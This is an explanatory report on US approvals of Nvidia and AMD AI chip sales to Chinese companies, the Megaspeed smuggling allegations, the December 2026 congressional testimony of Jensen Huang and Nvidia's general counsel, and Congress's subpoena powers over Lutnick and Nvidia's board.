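| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | None listed | 75,000 | Not mentioned |
| Kuaishou, a video app | None listed | 75,000 | Not mentioned |
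| Other buyers (by subtraction) | About 308,000 | None | Not mentioned |

The other buyers probably include the online retailer JD.com, which Reuters named in May as one of about ten companies that the United States had cleared to buy the chips. The US government also licensed Lenovo and Foxconn to distribute them.

The figures suggest that officials did adopt a limit of 75,000, but a looser one than Bloomberg had described. Under the March proposal, AMD's chips would have counted toward the same limit as Nvidia's. Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology groups, each received approval for twice that limit, with 75,000 Nvidia chips and another 75,000 AMD chips for wholly owned subsidiaries. BIS may have treated each subsidiary as a separate customer, or applied the limit to each maker separately.

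Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the records showed restraint. He told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". The ratio is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds, because Nvidia may have asked for more chips than it needed, expecting officials to cut the number, when it requested 445,000 for a single customer. Some of the other applications may have been pending rather than refused.

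In its applications, Nvidia named two Chinese intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". *The New York Times* had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions. Neither replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Nvidia and AMD nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. BIS needed to check those ratings because sellers benefit from a low one.

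Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales through the two companies, but he did not say that it had. Wyden and Neal accused Commerce of approving sales to "cutout" companies that were not at their listed addresses. If that is right, a license naming a well-known buyer such as Tencent offers limited protection, because the chips could be diverted before they reach the buyer.

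### How many chips arrived

An export license permits a sale but does not require it. The records Mast published mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11. Three days later Reuters reported that no H200 had reached any of the ten companies, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

By then China was the main obstacle to the sales. Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid depending on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. In July, Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI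 chips to China*, 2026).

Nvidia's accounts give a rough check on this. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At about $30,000 per H200, that would be about 80,000 chips, or around one in seven of the Nvidia chips approved by May.

Reuters reported in November that far more H200s, about 600,000, were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is slightly more than BIS had approved for Nvidia by May, so either BIS approved more afterwards or the estimate is too high. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips are there under these licenses, the US government has already approved their export, and Beijing can decide when Chinese companies get them.

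Nvidia has since stopped shipping its Hopper-generation H200 chips to China. Colette Kress told investors on November 17 that the company had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Export licenses normally last four years, so Nvidia could start again unless Commerce suspends its licenses.

### The buyers on the Pentagon's list

Earlier in 2026, some members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to "suspend or reconsider" Nvidia's licenses for China and carry out a full national security review, according to a November statement by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks. The senators said Nvidia had since reportedly received approval to export hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them to "companies tied to China's military".

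Mast's records confirmed the number and partly supported the second claim. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Their share of Nvidia's approved chips is about a third.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent there. He said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. His percentage is correct for the sales approved, but the records do not show who received chips.

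Being on the list is also weaker evidence than the name suggests. The Pentagon can list a company for links to the Chinese defense industry even if most of its customers are shoppers and gamers. Alibaba and Tencent both deny being military companies. The list mainly stops the Pentagon from doing business with the companies. It does not forbid American firms to sell to them, so BIS could lawfully approve these licenses. Bloomberg Law reported that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared them. Tencent cannot be one of those, because the Pentagon listed it in January 2025.

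Even so, one part of the government was publicly warning about Tencent while another was approving 150,000 advanced chips for it. Commerce may have had a good explanation, such as a condition barring the chips' use in military work, but it has not published one. Nvidia says only that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

### The arguments over selling to China

Huang and Lutnick have made similar arguments for these sales. Developers who write AI software for Nvidia's chips also rely on its programming tools, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, American companies earn the revenue and set the technical standards, while Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have fewer customers. In April Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according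 to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Opponents reply that China gets the computing power immediately, whatever happens to its dependence later. Mast told a hearing in January that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if it had free access to Nvidia's chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Witnesses there doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and its military. In April, Mast and Rick Crawford said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that export controls had "strengthened America's advantage". They spoke just after a classified briefing, so the public cannot check their evidence.

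Rasgon dismissed the shipments as "a rounding error" compared with the whole market, but they are large for a single developer. The 75,000 H200s approved for one buyer would have made one of the world's biggest AI computing clusters in 2024, and such chips are still useful.

Beijing's restrictions weaken the case for the sales. They suggest that Chinese leaders agree with Huang and Lutnick that American chips would create dependence, but they also show that China can refuse to become dependent. Beijing can admit enough H200s to help its leading companies through a shortage and still push everyone else toward Chinese chips. The United States would then supply the computing power and get little of the lasting influence that was supposed to justify the sales. The small deliveries of 2026 look more like this outcome than like the market Huang hoped to keep.

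### What Bacon still does not know

Bacon can learn from Mast's records which agency approved the sales, how many chips it approved and for whom. The committee's announcement names BIS but no individual official. BIS told CNBC that its decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", but did not name those agencies or describe their advice.

The War Department's advice matters most for the companies on the Pentagon's list. If the department recommended approving chip sales to Tencent, it shares responsibility with Commerce for a decision that conflicts with its own warnings. Commerce has much more to explain if it approved the sales over the department's objections.

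It is also unclear who shaped the January rule. BIS issued it but may not have written it. BIS has said that Treasury and the White House National Security Council wrote and directed its November rule on remote access. Nobody has given a comparable account of the H200 policy beyond Trump's announcement and the weeks of discussion before it.

Kessler is the obvious person to ask. Three House chairmen requested on November 12 that he appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The same day, Wyden and Neal asked Lutnick to preserve all records of how his department considered and approved Nvidia's applications. Those records should include the other departments' recommendations.

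## What did Huang and Nvidia's lawyer tell Congress in December?

Huang testified to Congress behind closed doors on December 1, 2026, and before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. House members interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, on December 2. Huang said he now believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied giving secrets to Alice Huang and said he knew or remembered little about Nvidia's business with Megaspeed. Teter contradicted him on when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

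For a few days the public knew about the closed interviews only from what members told reporters. House Republicans then published both transcripts, Huang's on December 4 and Teter's on December 7.

### The closed interviews

The chairmen and ranking members of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang and Nvidia's lawyer under oath. The House Intelligence Committee had planned to take part but did not question them. Huang met a Democrat from that committee, which angered a Republican chairman, according to a video published with CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

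Huang's interview lasted nearly 12 hours and fills 253 pages, according to Ruwitch's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He also said "I don't know" 122 times, by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's count, so he gave one of these answers about every three minutes. Early on, an investigator asked whether he had a memory disorder, and Huang said, "I don't believe so," according to Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026).

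The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists things Huang did not know or recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it earned from them, what checks it had made on the company, and why it stopped selling to it. The document also notes that he had 27 days to prepare.

Lawyers tell witnesses not to guess under oath, and few chief executives know the sales figures for every customer, which makes some of this less strange. But Huang had reason to know the figures for Megaspeed, and he could have asked his staff for them. Megaspeed was a large customer at its peak, a woman he was seeing helped run it, and by December it was the main subject of several investigations into Nvidia.

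Teter answered questions for about nine hours the next day. Afterwards Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, said the two differed on Nvidia's security policies, the diversion of chips, and the Chinese military's use of them (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview*).

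Nvidia did not address the contradiction. It told *Newsweek* that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and reflected the company's commitment to a partnership between industry and government.

The chairmen have described Teter so inconsistently that their characterizations are a poor guide to either witness. Political Wire's *Nvidia Lawyer Contradicts Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that they called him forthright, in contrast to Huang. But Moolenaar also accused him of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage and of shifting responsibility to subordinates. By December 7 both chairmen were praising his "candor".

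### When Huang learned that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed

The clearest contradiction concerns the "no sell" list. Teter testified that he ordered the block on Megaspeed himself and told Huang about it "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said.

Huang had testified the day before that he found out "quite a bit later". He could not confirm when the sales stopped and did not recall knowing the reason. "Nobody asked me," he said. He added that Megaspeed was a small customer by then, and that his relationship with Alice Huang could not have affected whether his staff told him, because none of them knew about it.

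One of them is wrong, though not necessarily lying. Huang acknowledged discussing Megaspeed with Teter at some point but did not recall the details, so he may have forgotten this conversation. Each man also benefits from his own account, Huang because it distances him from decisions about Megaspeed and Teter because it means his chief executive approved the block.

Teter's version is kinder to Huang in one respect. In it, Huang agreed at once to cut off a company that a woman he had been seeing had helped to run, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that he was protecting it. If Huang's own version is accurate, nobody can say how he would have reacted.

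### June or October

Teter also disputed the government's date for when Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. The Justice and Commerce departments said in their November statement that this happened in June 2025, but Teter testified that he gave the order in October 2025. He said Nvidia had not given the government the June date and that, as far as he knew, neither department had checked it with the company. He suggested officials might have "read it in the reporting".

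Teter said Nvidia had sent people to inspect Megaspeed's facilities in Malaysia. They told him that Megaspeed would not let them open crates because the Malaysian government was supposedly doing its own inspection. He said he decided that Nvidia should stop selling if his people could not see everything. He was "certain" that Nvidia restricted sales in October, but he also said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October," which leaves some room for an earlier restriction.

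Teter had little reason to invent the later date, because it makes Nvidia look worse by implying that the company took four more months to act. If he is right, Nvidia could have kept supplying Megaspeed after federal agents and Singaporean police visited its premises in June, which makes Warren and Coons's claim about a "continued flow" of chips more plausible. It would also mean that Nvidia had not yet cut Megaspeed off when Teter corresponded about it with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in August 2025.

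October was also the month when *The New York Times* published its investigation of Megaspeed and Senator Cotton wrote to Lutnick. Teter gave the failed inspection as his reason for the block, and it is a good one, but the publicity could have made the decision easier. Nvidia's shipping records would show when the last order left.

Huang testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Teter was more cautious, saying that Nvidia's staff had not physically verified every processor at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale diversion or diversion after their checks. Megaspeed denies the allegation, but Teter's testimony makes Nvidia's checks weaker evidence of its innocence.

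### What Alice Huang asked Nvidia for

Teter first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when Raymond Teh, a senior Nvidia executive, told him about a meeting on the Singapore government's investigation of her. Jensen Huang, senior Nvidia executive Jay Puri and a lawyer for Megaspeed attended the meeting. Teter said he then began talking to Megaspeed and BIS because he understood senior executives wanted him to find out what was going on.

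The chairmen described the same events more bluntly in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), saying that Nvidia had engaged with the US government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about the Singapore investigation. They want to know whether Huang had the company "take improper actions" on her behalf and Megaspeed's.

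This is probably the most damaging part of the December testimony for Huang. He sat in a meeting about an investigation of a woman with whom he had a secret relationship, and the people who acted on it did not know about the relationship. A supplier may otherwise reasonably ask a regulator why the police are interested in a big customer. Mast told CNN he believed that Teter was "truthfully not aware" of the affair. If Teter had known, he would have had an obvious reason to keep Huang out of the matter and tell the board.

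It also makes the suspicion that Nvidia influenced Commerce's inquiry more precise. Investigators can ask who called the meeting, whether Huang asked for the approach to BIS, and whether anyone told Alice Huang what BIS said. The last would be the most serious, because a suspect could use the information to hide evidence.

Meeks said Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations at Nvidia. Such a job would have put her in regular contact with officials who write export rules. That access would have suited a Chinese intelligence asset, but also an ambitious executive whose company was in trouble with regulators.

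### The devices in Shanghai

Huang testified that in 2024 he left Alice Huang alone in a room in Shanghai with his computer and smartphone. When asked, he said he believed he had also fallen asleep in a room with her while the devices were there, in Shanghai that same year. Raw Story, citing ABC News, reported that he keeps nonpublic information about Nvidia on his devices but did not believe they held any about its dealings with the government.

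That goes further than possible access, but it is not evidence that she copied anything. A trained person could copy a great deal from an unlocked phone in a few minutes, though a locked, well-encrypted one is much harder. Huang might never have noticed either way. If he still has the devices he carried in 2024, experts might find traces of copying on them.

Teter did not defend Huang's decision to take his personal devices to China. "I don't know what Jensen was thinking," he said. Many companies give executives blank phones and laptops for such trips because they assume someone may access them.

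Huang described his communication with Alice Huang as "sporadic", beginning in late 2023 and ending a few months before the interview. That covers the whole period in which Megaspeed is known to have bought its $4.8 billion of chips. He could not recall whether the relationship led to more business conversations, or whether she was ever with him when he communicated with Trump. He said he did not know Kang Wei, whom the committee described as her alleged husband.

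He also held a security clearance for at least part of this time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the clearance's terms required him to disclose his affairs to the government, and he did not recall whether he had. He also did not recall receiving the usual security training, which includes the standard warning about foreigners who seek close relationships with people in sensitive jobs.

In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat, thought this addressed only half the danger. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a partial transcript of the hearing's third hour, Gallego told him that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, and that he had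 been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying Congress.

Influence would be harder to prove than a leak, because Huang had commercial reasons to want sales to China and would probably have lobbied for them even if he had never met her. But his denial about confidential information does not answer Gallego, because she could have encouraged him to lobby without receiving any.

### Whether anyone could be so naive

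Huang testified that the relationship never raised a red flag for him, but several senators refused to believe him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Senators baffled by Jensen Huang's non-answers on Alice Huang*, reported that senators asked whether he expected them to believe he was so naive, and whether he thought Elvis was still alive. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had accused Commerce of letting China evade the controls, asked the Elvis question.

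*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that arrogance explained Huang's mistakes better than naivety. Pete Ricketts had already said that Huang had no credibility, and he now questioned it in person. He also wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors, who could say what Huang had told them and when.

In his answers to the House, Huang said he was not aware that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology, that the FBI had publicly warned about Chinese spying, or that China's military used Nvidia chips. Two days later, he wrote to the Senate that he "of course" knew that China, "along with every other global power," wanted the most sophisticated AI chips.

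The two positions are only just compatible, because someone can know that a government wants his product without thinking about its spies. Huang wrote that he had spent 30 years on engineering and had not seen clearly enough, "until recently", where Nvidia stood in geopolitics. But by 2024 Nvidia had been redesigning chips for two years to comply with American restrictions on sales to China, so he had good reason to consider China a risk even if he did not think of Alice Huang as one.

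Carelessness would also explain the devices better than disloyalty. Someone knowingly passing secrets would have had safer ways to do it than leaving a phone in a room.

### What Huang now says about smuggling

Huang said publicly in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1, House investigators repeatedly asked him whether he stood by that statement. He would not say, and pointed instead to Nvidia's export procedures. He said he had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny them, and considered it a "complex problem".

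Huang went further in public when Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked him about smuggling early in the hearing. "Regretfully," Huang said, he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He also conceded it was "possible" that chips had been diverted to China (Bomey and Curi, 2026, *Jensen Huang testimony*).

Huang spoke of computers rather than chips, which places the problem further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells many of its processors to manufacturers that build them into servers and sell those to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. A smuggler can buy at any of these stages, and Nvidia may be two or three companies removed from the sale. Prosecutors' interest in Super Micro, a server maker, fits this pattern.

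Teter acknowledged, however, that Nvidia must not ship to a manufacturer if it knows the servers will go to a cloud company that is diverting chips.

Huang worded this point carefully, writing that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. His claim covers only what he and Nvidia believed. Nvidia could have believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips and still have broken the export rules, which count conscious disregard of the facts as knowledge.

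Huang's testimony was also weak on rented chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China to train AI models on Blackwells, which it may not sell there. In his opening statement, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia can find out who owns a data center more easily than who is renting from it. But the remote access rule that Commerce issued in November requires exporters to ask, so Nvidia will have much less excuse for not knowing in 2027 than it had in 2025.

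### Warren's accusation that Huang lied

Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with". She wanted to know how he had increased Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and "why our government let him do that". She accused him of lying repeatedly to the public, to investors and "perhaps" to regulators to justify selling chips to China. *Warren grills Jensen Huang over national security, chip diversion in committee hearing* (Yormick, 2026) reports that she also called Nvidia's actions an "ongoing threat" to the country.

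Huang denied it, saying, "I made statements that were truthful" (quoted in Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

His 2025 remark about diversion is the obvious test of the charge. He no longer defends it, but to show that he lied, Warren would need to show that he knew of evidence of diversion when he spoke. Teter's interview gives her a little support, because Nvidia knew that Commerce had carried out checks at Megaspeed in late 2024 to see whether Megaspeed's chips were where they should be. The checks suggest that Commerce was suspicious, but they don't prove diversion, and it is not clear that anyone told Huang about them.

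Still, Huang's claim of "no evidence of any" diversion was sweeping, given that Nvidia had not physically verified all the chips at one of its largest suspicious customers. He could truthfully have said that he knew of none.

The standard is lower for statements to investors. Under American securities law, a company can be liable for a false statement that its executives made recklessly, without caring whether it was true. Huang's best defense against Warren is that he did not know, but that defense is weaker against a shareholder who asks why he spoke so confidently. The Securities and Exchange Commission is already examining Nvidia's disclosures.

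Members of both parties made the accusation of dishonesty, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). Scott was more careful in his opening remarks. He told Huang that his moral failings were his own, promised "a quest for facts, not a witch hunt", and offered him a choice between the "cleanup crew" and the "coverup crew". He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

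Three days before the hearing, an official at the Justice Department told *Newsweek* that it had no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had done anything wrong. Prosecutors may know much more about Megaspeed than the senators do, but Huang could have misled the public about smuggling without committing an export crime.

### The price of selling to China

Huang also testified about how he and Trump settled the government's share of H200 sales. "President Trump started at 50 percent," he told the House. Huang suggested 15%, the rate Nvidia had accepted for its weaker H20, and Trump decided on 25%. Huang said 50% would have made it very difficult to earn any profit.

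The president personally negotiated the government's cut with the chief executive of the company that wanted permission, and BIS wrote the security conditions afterwards. That is a strange order for a national security decision, because a higher price doesn't make a chip less useful to China's military.

The chairmen were also concerned about those conditions because, they said, Nvidia had helped Chinese companies, including Alibaba, negotiate them. Nvidia has cited the "strict conditions" on the licenses as a reason not to worry about the licenses. The conditions are less reassuring if Nvidia was helping the buyers bargain over them, although suppliers often help customers with paperwork, and a buyer has to understand what it is agreeing to.

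Huang told the House that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America too. In his Senate statement, he wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than anyone else. The two positions are consistent because Nvidia now has a newer line, Vera Rubin, but they show how much further he would go than current policy.

When asked about Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom, he said the administration had not requested a specific sum but "presented options of what other people have done", and that Nvidia's board chose the amount. On December 7 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to him asking for more records. According to Inquisitr, Blumenthal's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Nvidia committed $5 million in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Trump announced the H200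 sales five weeks after the $20 million payment.

Blumenthal said this "bears every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme". The timing makes it look worse than a single gift would, and someone should explain why Nvidia multiplied its contribution by five within weeks. Judging by the other donors' gifts, one innocent explanation is that a company as rich as Nvidia might have been embarrassed to give less than Apple.

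### Nvidia's new safeguards

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The two executives will help lead the staff who vet sales and look for warning signs. He also promised stronger physical security, cybersecurity and training, and said the chief security officer would now report directly to him.

Huang told the House that Teter had "ultimate control" of export compliance. Teter called it a "team and companywide effort", although he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team. He also did not accept responsibility for the damage to Nvidia's credibility. The company needs clearer lines of responsibility, and a compliance chief with a defined job would at least give Congress someone to question.

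Having the security chief report to Huang gives security more weight inside the company, but it is more awkward because Huang's own conduct caused the worst security scare in the company's history. A security chief with concerns about Huang would be raising them with his own boss. The board's new national security committee is therefore the more important change, if the security chief can go to it without Huang's permission.

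Huang also cited Fleet Intelligence, technology that Nvidia has deployed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He did not explain in his statement how it works. In December 2025, Nvidia described monitoring software of this kind that data center owners could choose to install. The software reports on the condition of their chips and can estimate a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is fairly close. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because a poor connection also causes delays.

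Software like this can help an honest owner notice that machines have gone missing, but a dishonest owner can decline to install it or disconnect the computers from the internet. Timing is too imprecise to distinguish places that are near each other, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The software also cannot detect remote access, because the chip doesn't move when a company in China rents one in Malaysia.

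To catch smugglers, Nvidia would have to make every advanced chip report its location and investigate any that didn't. Someone would still have to check in person, as Nvidia's inspectors tried to do in Malaysia. Huang wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work on it together.

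## What can Congress compel, and what is it trying to change in law?

Congress cannot remove Huang. Nvidia's directors choose the chief executive, shareholders elect the directors, and the Constitution forbids Congress from passing a law that punishes a named person. Congress could set general conditions, such as requiring a chipmaker's senior executives to undergo security vetting before the company can get an export license, but the main chip bills now before it do not address who runs Nvidia. Members have much more power to investigate the company's dealings with the government and to change what Nvidia may sell.

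### Asking officials to keep their records

Any member can ask a department to preserve documents. Warren and Coons wrote on November 11 to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. They asked for written confirmation by November 17 that staff had received instructions to keep the records, and for a briefing to Congress on the security risks, according to the text published by the Senate Banking Committee.

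Besides the files on Megaspeed, they listed notes and transcripts of Huang's conversations with Trump. They also wanted records of Lutnick's invitation to Huang to meet Trump at Mar-a-Lago in April 2025, the month the administration restricted H20 sales to China. They asked as well for any legal or policy analysis of whether to warn Nvidia about Chinese spies. Such an analysis, if one exists, could explain why nobody gave Huang a defensive briefing.

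The two senators were in the minority and could not enforce any of this. But federal law already required officials to keep most of these records, and destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime. After this letter, an official can hardly claim not to have known that anyone wanted them. The main gap is messages on personal phones, which may never reach a government archive. Huang routinely deletes his messages, so the officials' copies may be the only ones left.

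It is unclear whether the three offices ever sent the confirmation. *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (Bragg, 2026) reported that on December 1 Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, demanded that Commerce retain all its documents and communications about Nvidia and Megaspeed. His demand carried more weight because he could follow it with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

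### Getting Lutnick to testify

Most witnesses come to Congress voluntarily, as Huang and Teter did. Lying to a committee is a crime even when the witness is not under oath, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the next administration could still prosecute a witness who lied this December, unless Trump had pardoned them.

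Lutnick had agreed to testify on December 10 but changed his mind. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling", said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to appear, and announced that he would also summon Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The committee then arranged a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). By that night the interview had become a public hearing. Lutnick wrote on X, "I have nothing to hide" (quoted from *The Economist* in Shalev, 2026, *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*).

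*Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that it took repeated negotiations, the threat of a subpoena and the White House's involvement to get Lutnick's commitment to appear. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, did not trust that commitment, and during Huang's hearing on December 3 he asked the committee to authorize a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear. "He reneged and then re-upped," Tillis said. The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible opposition, so Scott can now issue the subpoena without asking his colleagues again.

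This was an unusual step for Republicans against a Republican president's cabinet member. The next day, Trump called the vote "somewhat insulting" but added, "Let them issue the subpoena." A White House official told *Newsweek* on December 7 that the president "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick.

Axios has reported that Lutnick received a highly classified memo warning about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, and senators want to know how that affected his department's decisions on chip sales. In a letter of November 19, Greg Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked him whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the Megaspeed investigation, such as its evidence, its targets or the penalties under consideration. They also asked whether he had himself discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia and whether anyone at Commerce had objected to Kessler's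 involvement (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*).

A Commerce official has told *Newsweek* that Kessler did not explicitly authorize Nvidia to contact the investigators, and that when they told him Nvidia had done so, he instructed them to proceed "strictly by the book". Congress can ask Kessler to confirm this under oath and ask the investigators whether they remember it the same way.

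If Lutnick comes, he can still decline to answer, for example by saying that he cannot discuss an open criminal investigation or that his conversations with Trump are confidential. A subpoena to attend does not settle those objections. The committee would have to reject them, order him to answer and, if he still refused, try to enforce the order.

### What happens when a witness defies a subpoena

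The usual threat is criminal contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal, the full House or Senate votes, and the presiding officer sends the case to a US attorney. In the Senate, the law assigns that last step to the chamber's president, Vice President JD Vance. The law requires him to send the case, but he helped arrange the assurance that senators are asking about.

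The larger problem comes after the vote, because US attorneys work for the Justice Department, which has maintained since 1984 that it will not prosecute an official for obeying the president's claim of executive privilege. Executive privilege is the president's right to keep some executive branch discussions secret so that advisers can speak frankly. The Supreme Court recognized this right in 1974 but held that it has limits.

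A close precedent for Lutnick is the case of Wilbur Ross, Trump's first commerce secretary. In 2019 the House held Ross in contempt for withholding documents about the census after Trump had claimed privilege, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Todd Blanche now heads that department, and the assurance to Nvidia's board was based on his view of the evidence. If Lutnick or another official refused to discuss the assurance, the Senate would be asking Blanche's subordinates to prosecute.

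Congress can also sue, but that takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A special law lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court, but not against officials who assert a governmental privilege with the executive branch's authorization. In theory, either chamber could have its own officers arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

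A subpoena to Lutnick would work mainly by embarrassing him. That pressure is real because senators from his own party have voted for it, and it may already have worked, since he named a date only after Scott threatened him. Stalling would not help him much, because Warren takes over the committee in January and is unlikely to be gentler than Scott.

### Why the directors may be the better witnesses

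Nvidia's directors have fewer ways to refuse. At the December 3 hearing, Pete Ricketts called for the committee to subpoena them, and Scott and Warren signaled that they were open to summoning the entire board, Lotz and Pantazi reported. Because the outgoing and incoming chairs are both open to it, the plan can survive the change of party control in January.

The directors are private citizens, so they cannot claim executive privilege themselves. Trump could try to claim it for what his officials told them, but the claim would be weaker because the administration chose to share that information with an outside company. He would have a much stronger claim over Blanche's advice to him and Vance. The committee may therefore find it easier to learn what officials told the board than what they based it on.

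The Senate could also enforce a subpoena to the directors without Blanche's help, because its special law does apply to private witnesses. The Senate used it in 2016 against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified ads site, and won a court order for documents within five months. Criminal prosecution is possible too. Under President Biden the Justice Department convicted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two Trump allies who held no office when a House committee subpoenaed them, and each served four months in prison.

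Directors could still resist some questions. They might say that their lawyers' advice, including any findings from Joon Kim's investigation, is confidential. Congress has long maintained that attorney-client privilege does not bind it, though committees often respect it. A director who feared prosecution could refuse to give self-incriminating answers. The questions must also relate to something Congress could legislate on, which is easy to show for export controls and national security. It would be harder to justify a long inquiry into Huang's affairs with Nvidia employees.

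### The investigations planned for 2027

Democrats have promised several investigations once they take over the committees in January, and each person who promised one will have different powers.

Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries are in line to lead the two chambers, so they could schedule the full-chamber votes needed to hold someone in contempt. Robert Garcia's House oversight committee has the broadest jurisdiction and is the natural place to examine Trump's Nvidia shares and his contacts with the board. Ron Wyden's Senate Finance Committee oversees tariffs, including the 25% charge on H200 sales. Its chair also has a legal right to request anyone's tax returns from the Treasury.

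As ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Meeks can already request licensing information. If he becomes chair, as ranking members usually do when their party wins the House, he could also subpoena the advice that other departments gave on the H200 licenses. That advice would help answer Bacon's question.

Trump will still control the Justice Department and can still claim privilege. He can also fight in court until the new Congress, which begins in January and lasts two years, runs out of time. Such fights can last longer than that. Richard Neal, then chair of the House tax committee, requested Trump's tax returns in April 2019, but the Treasury refused and the committee received them only in November 2022. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, so any that Republicans issue now would need renewing on January 3.

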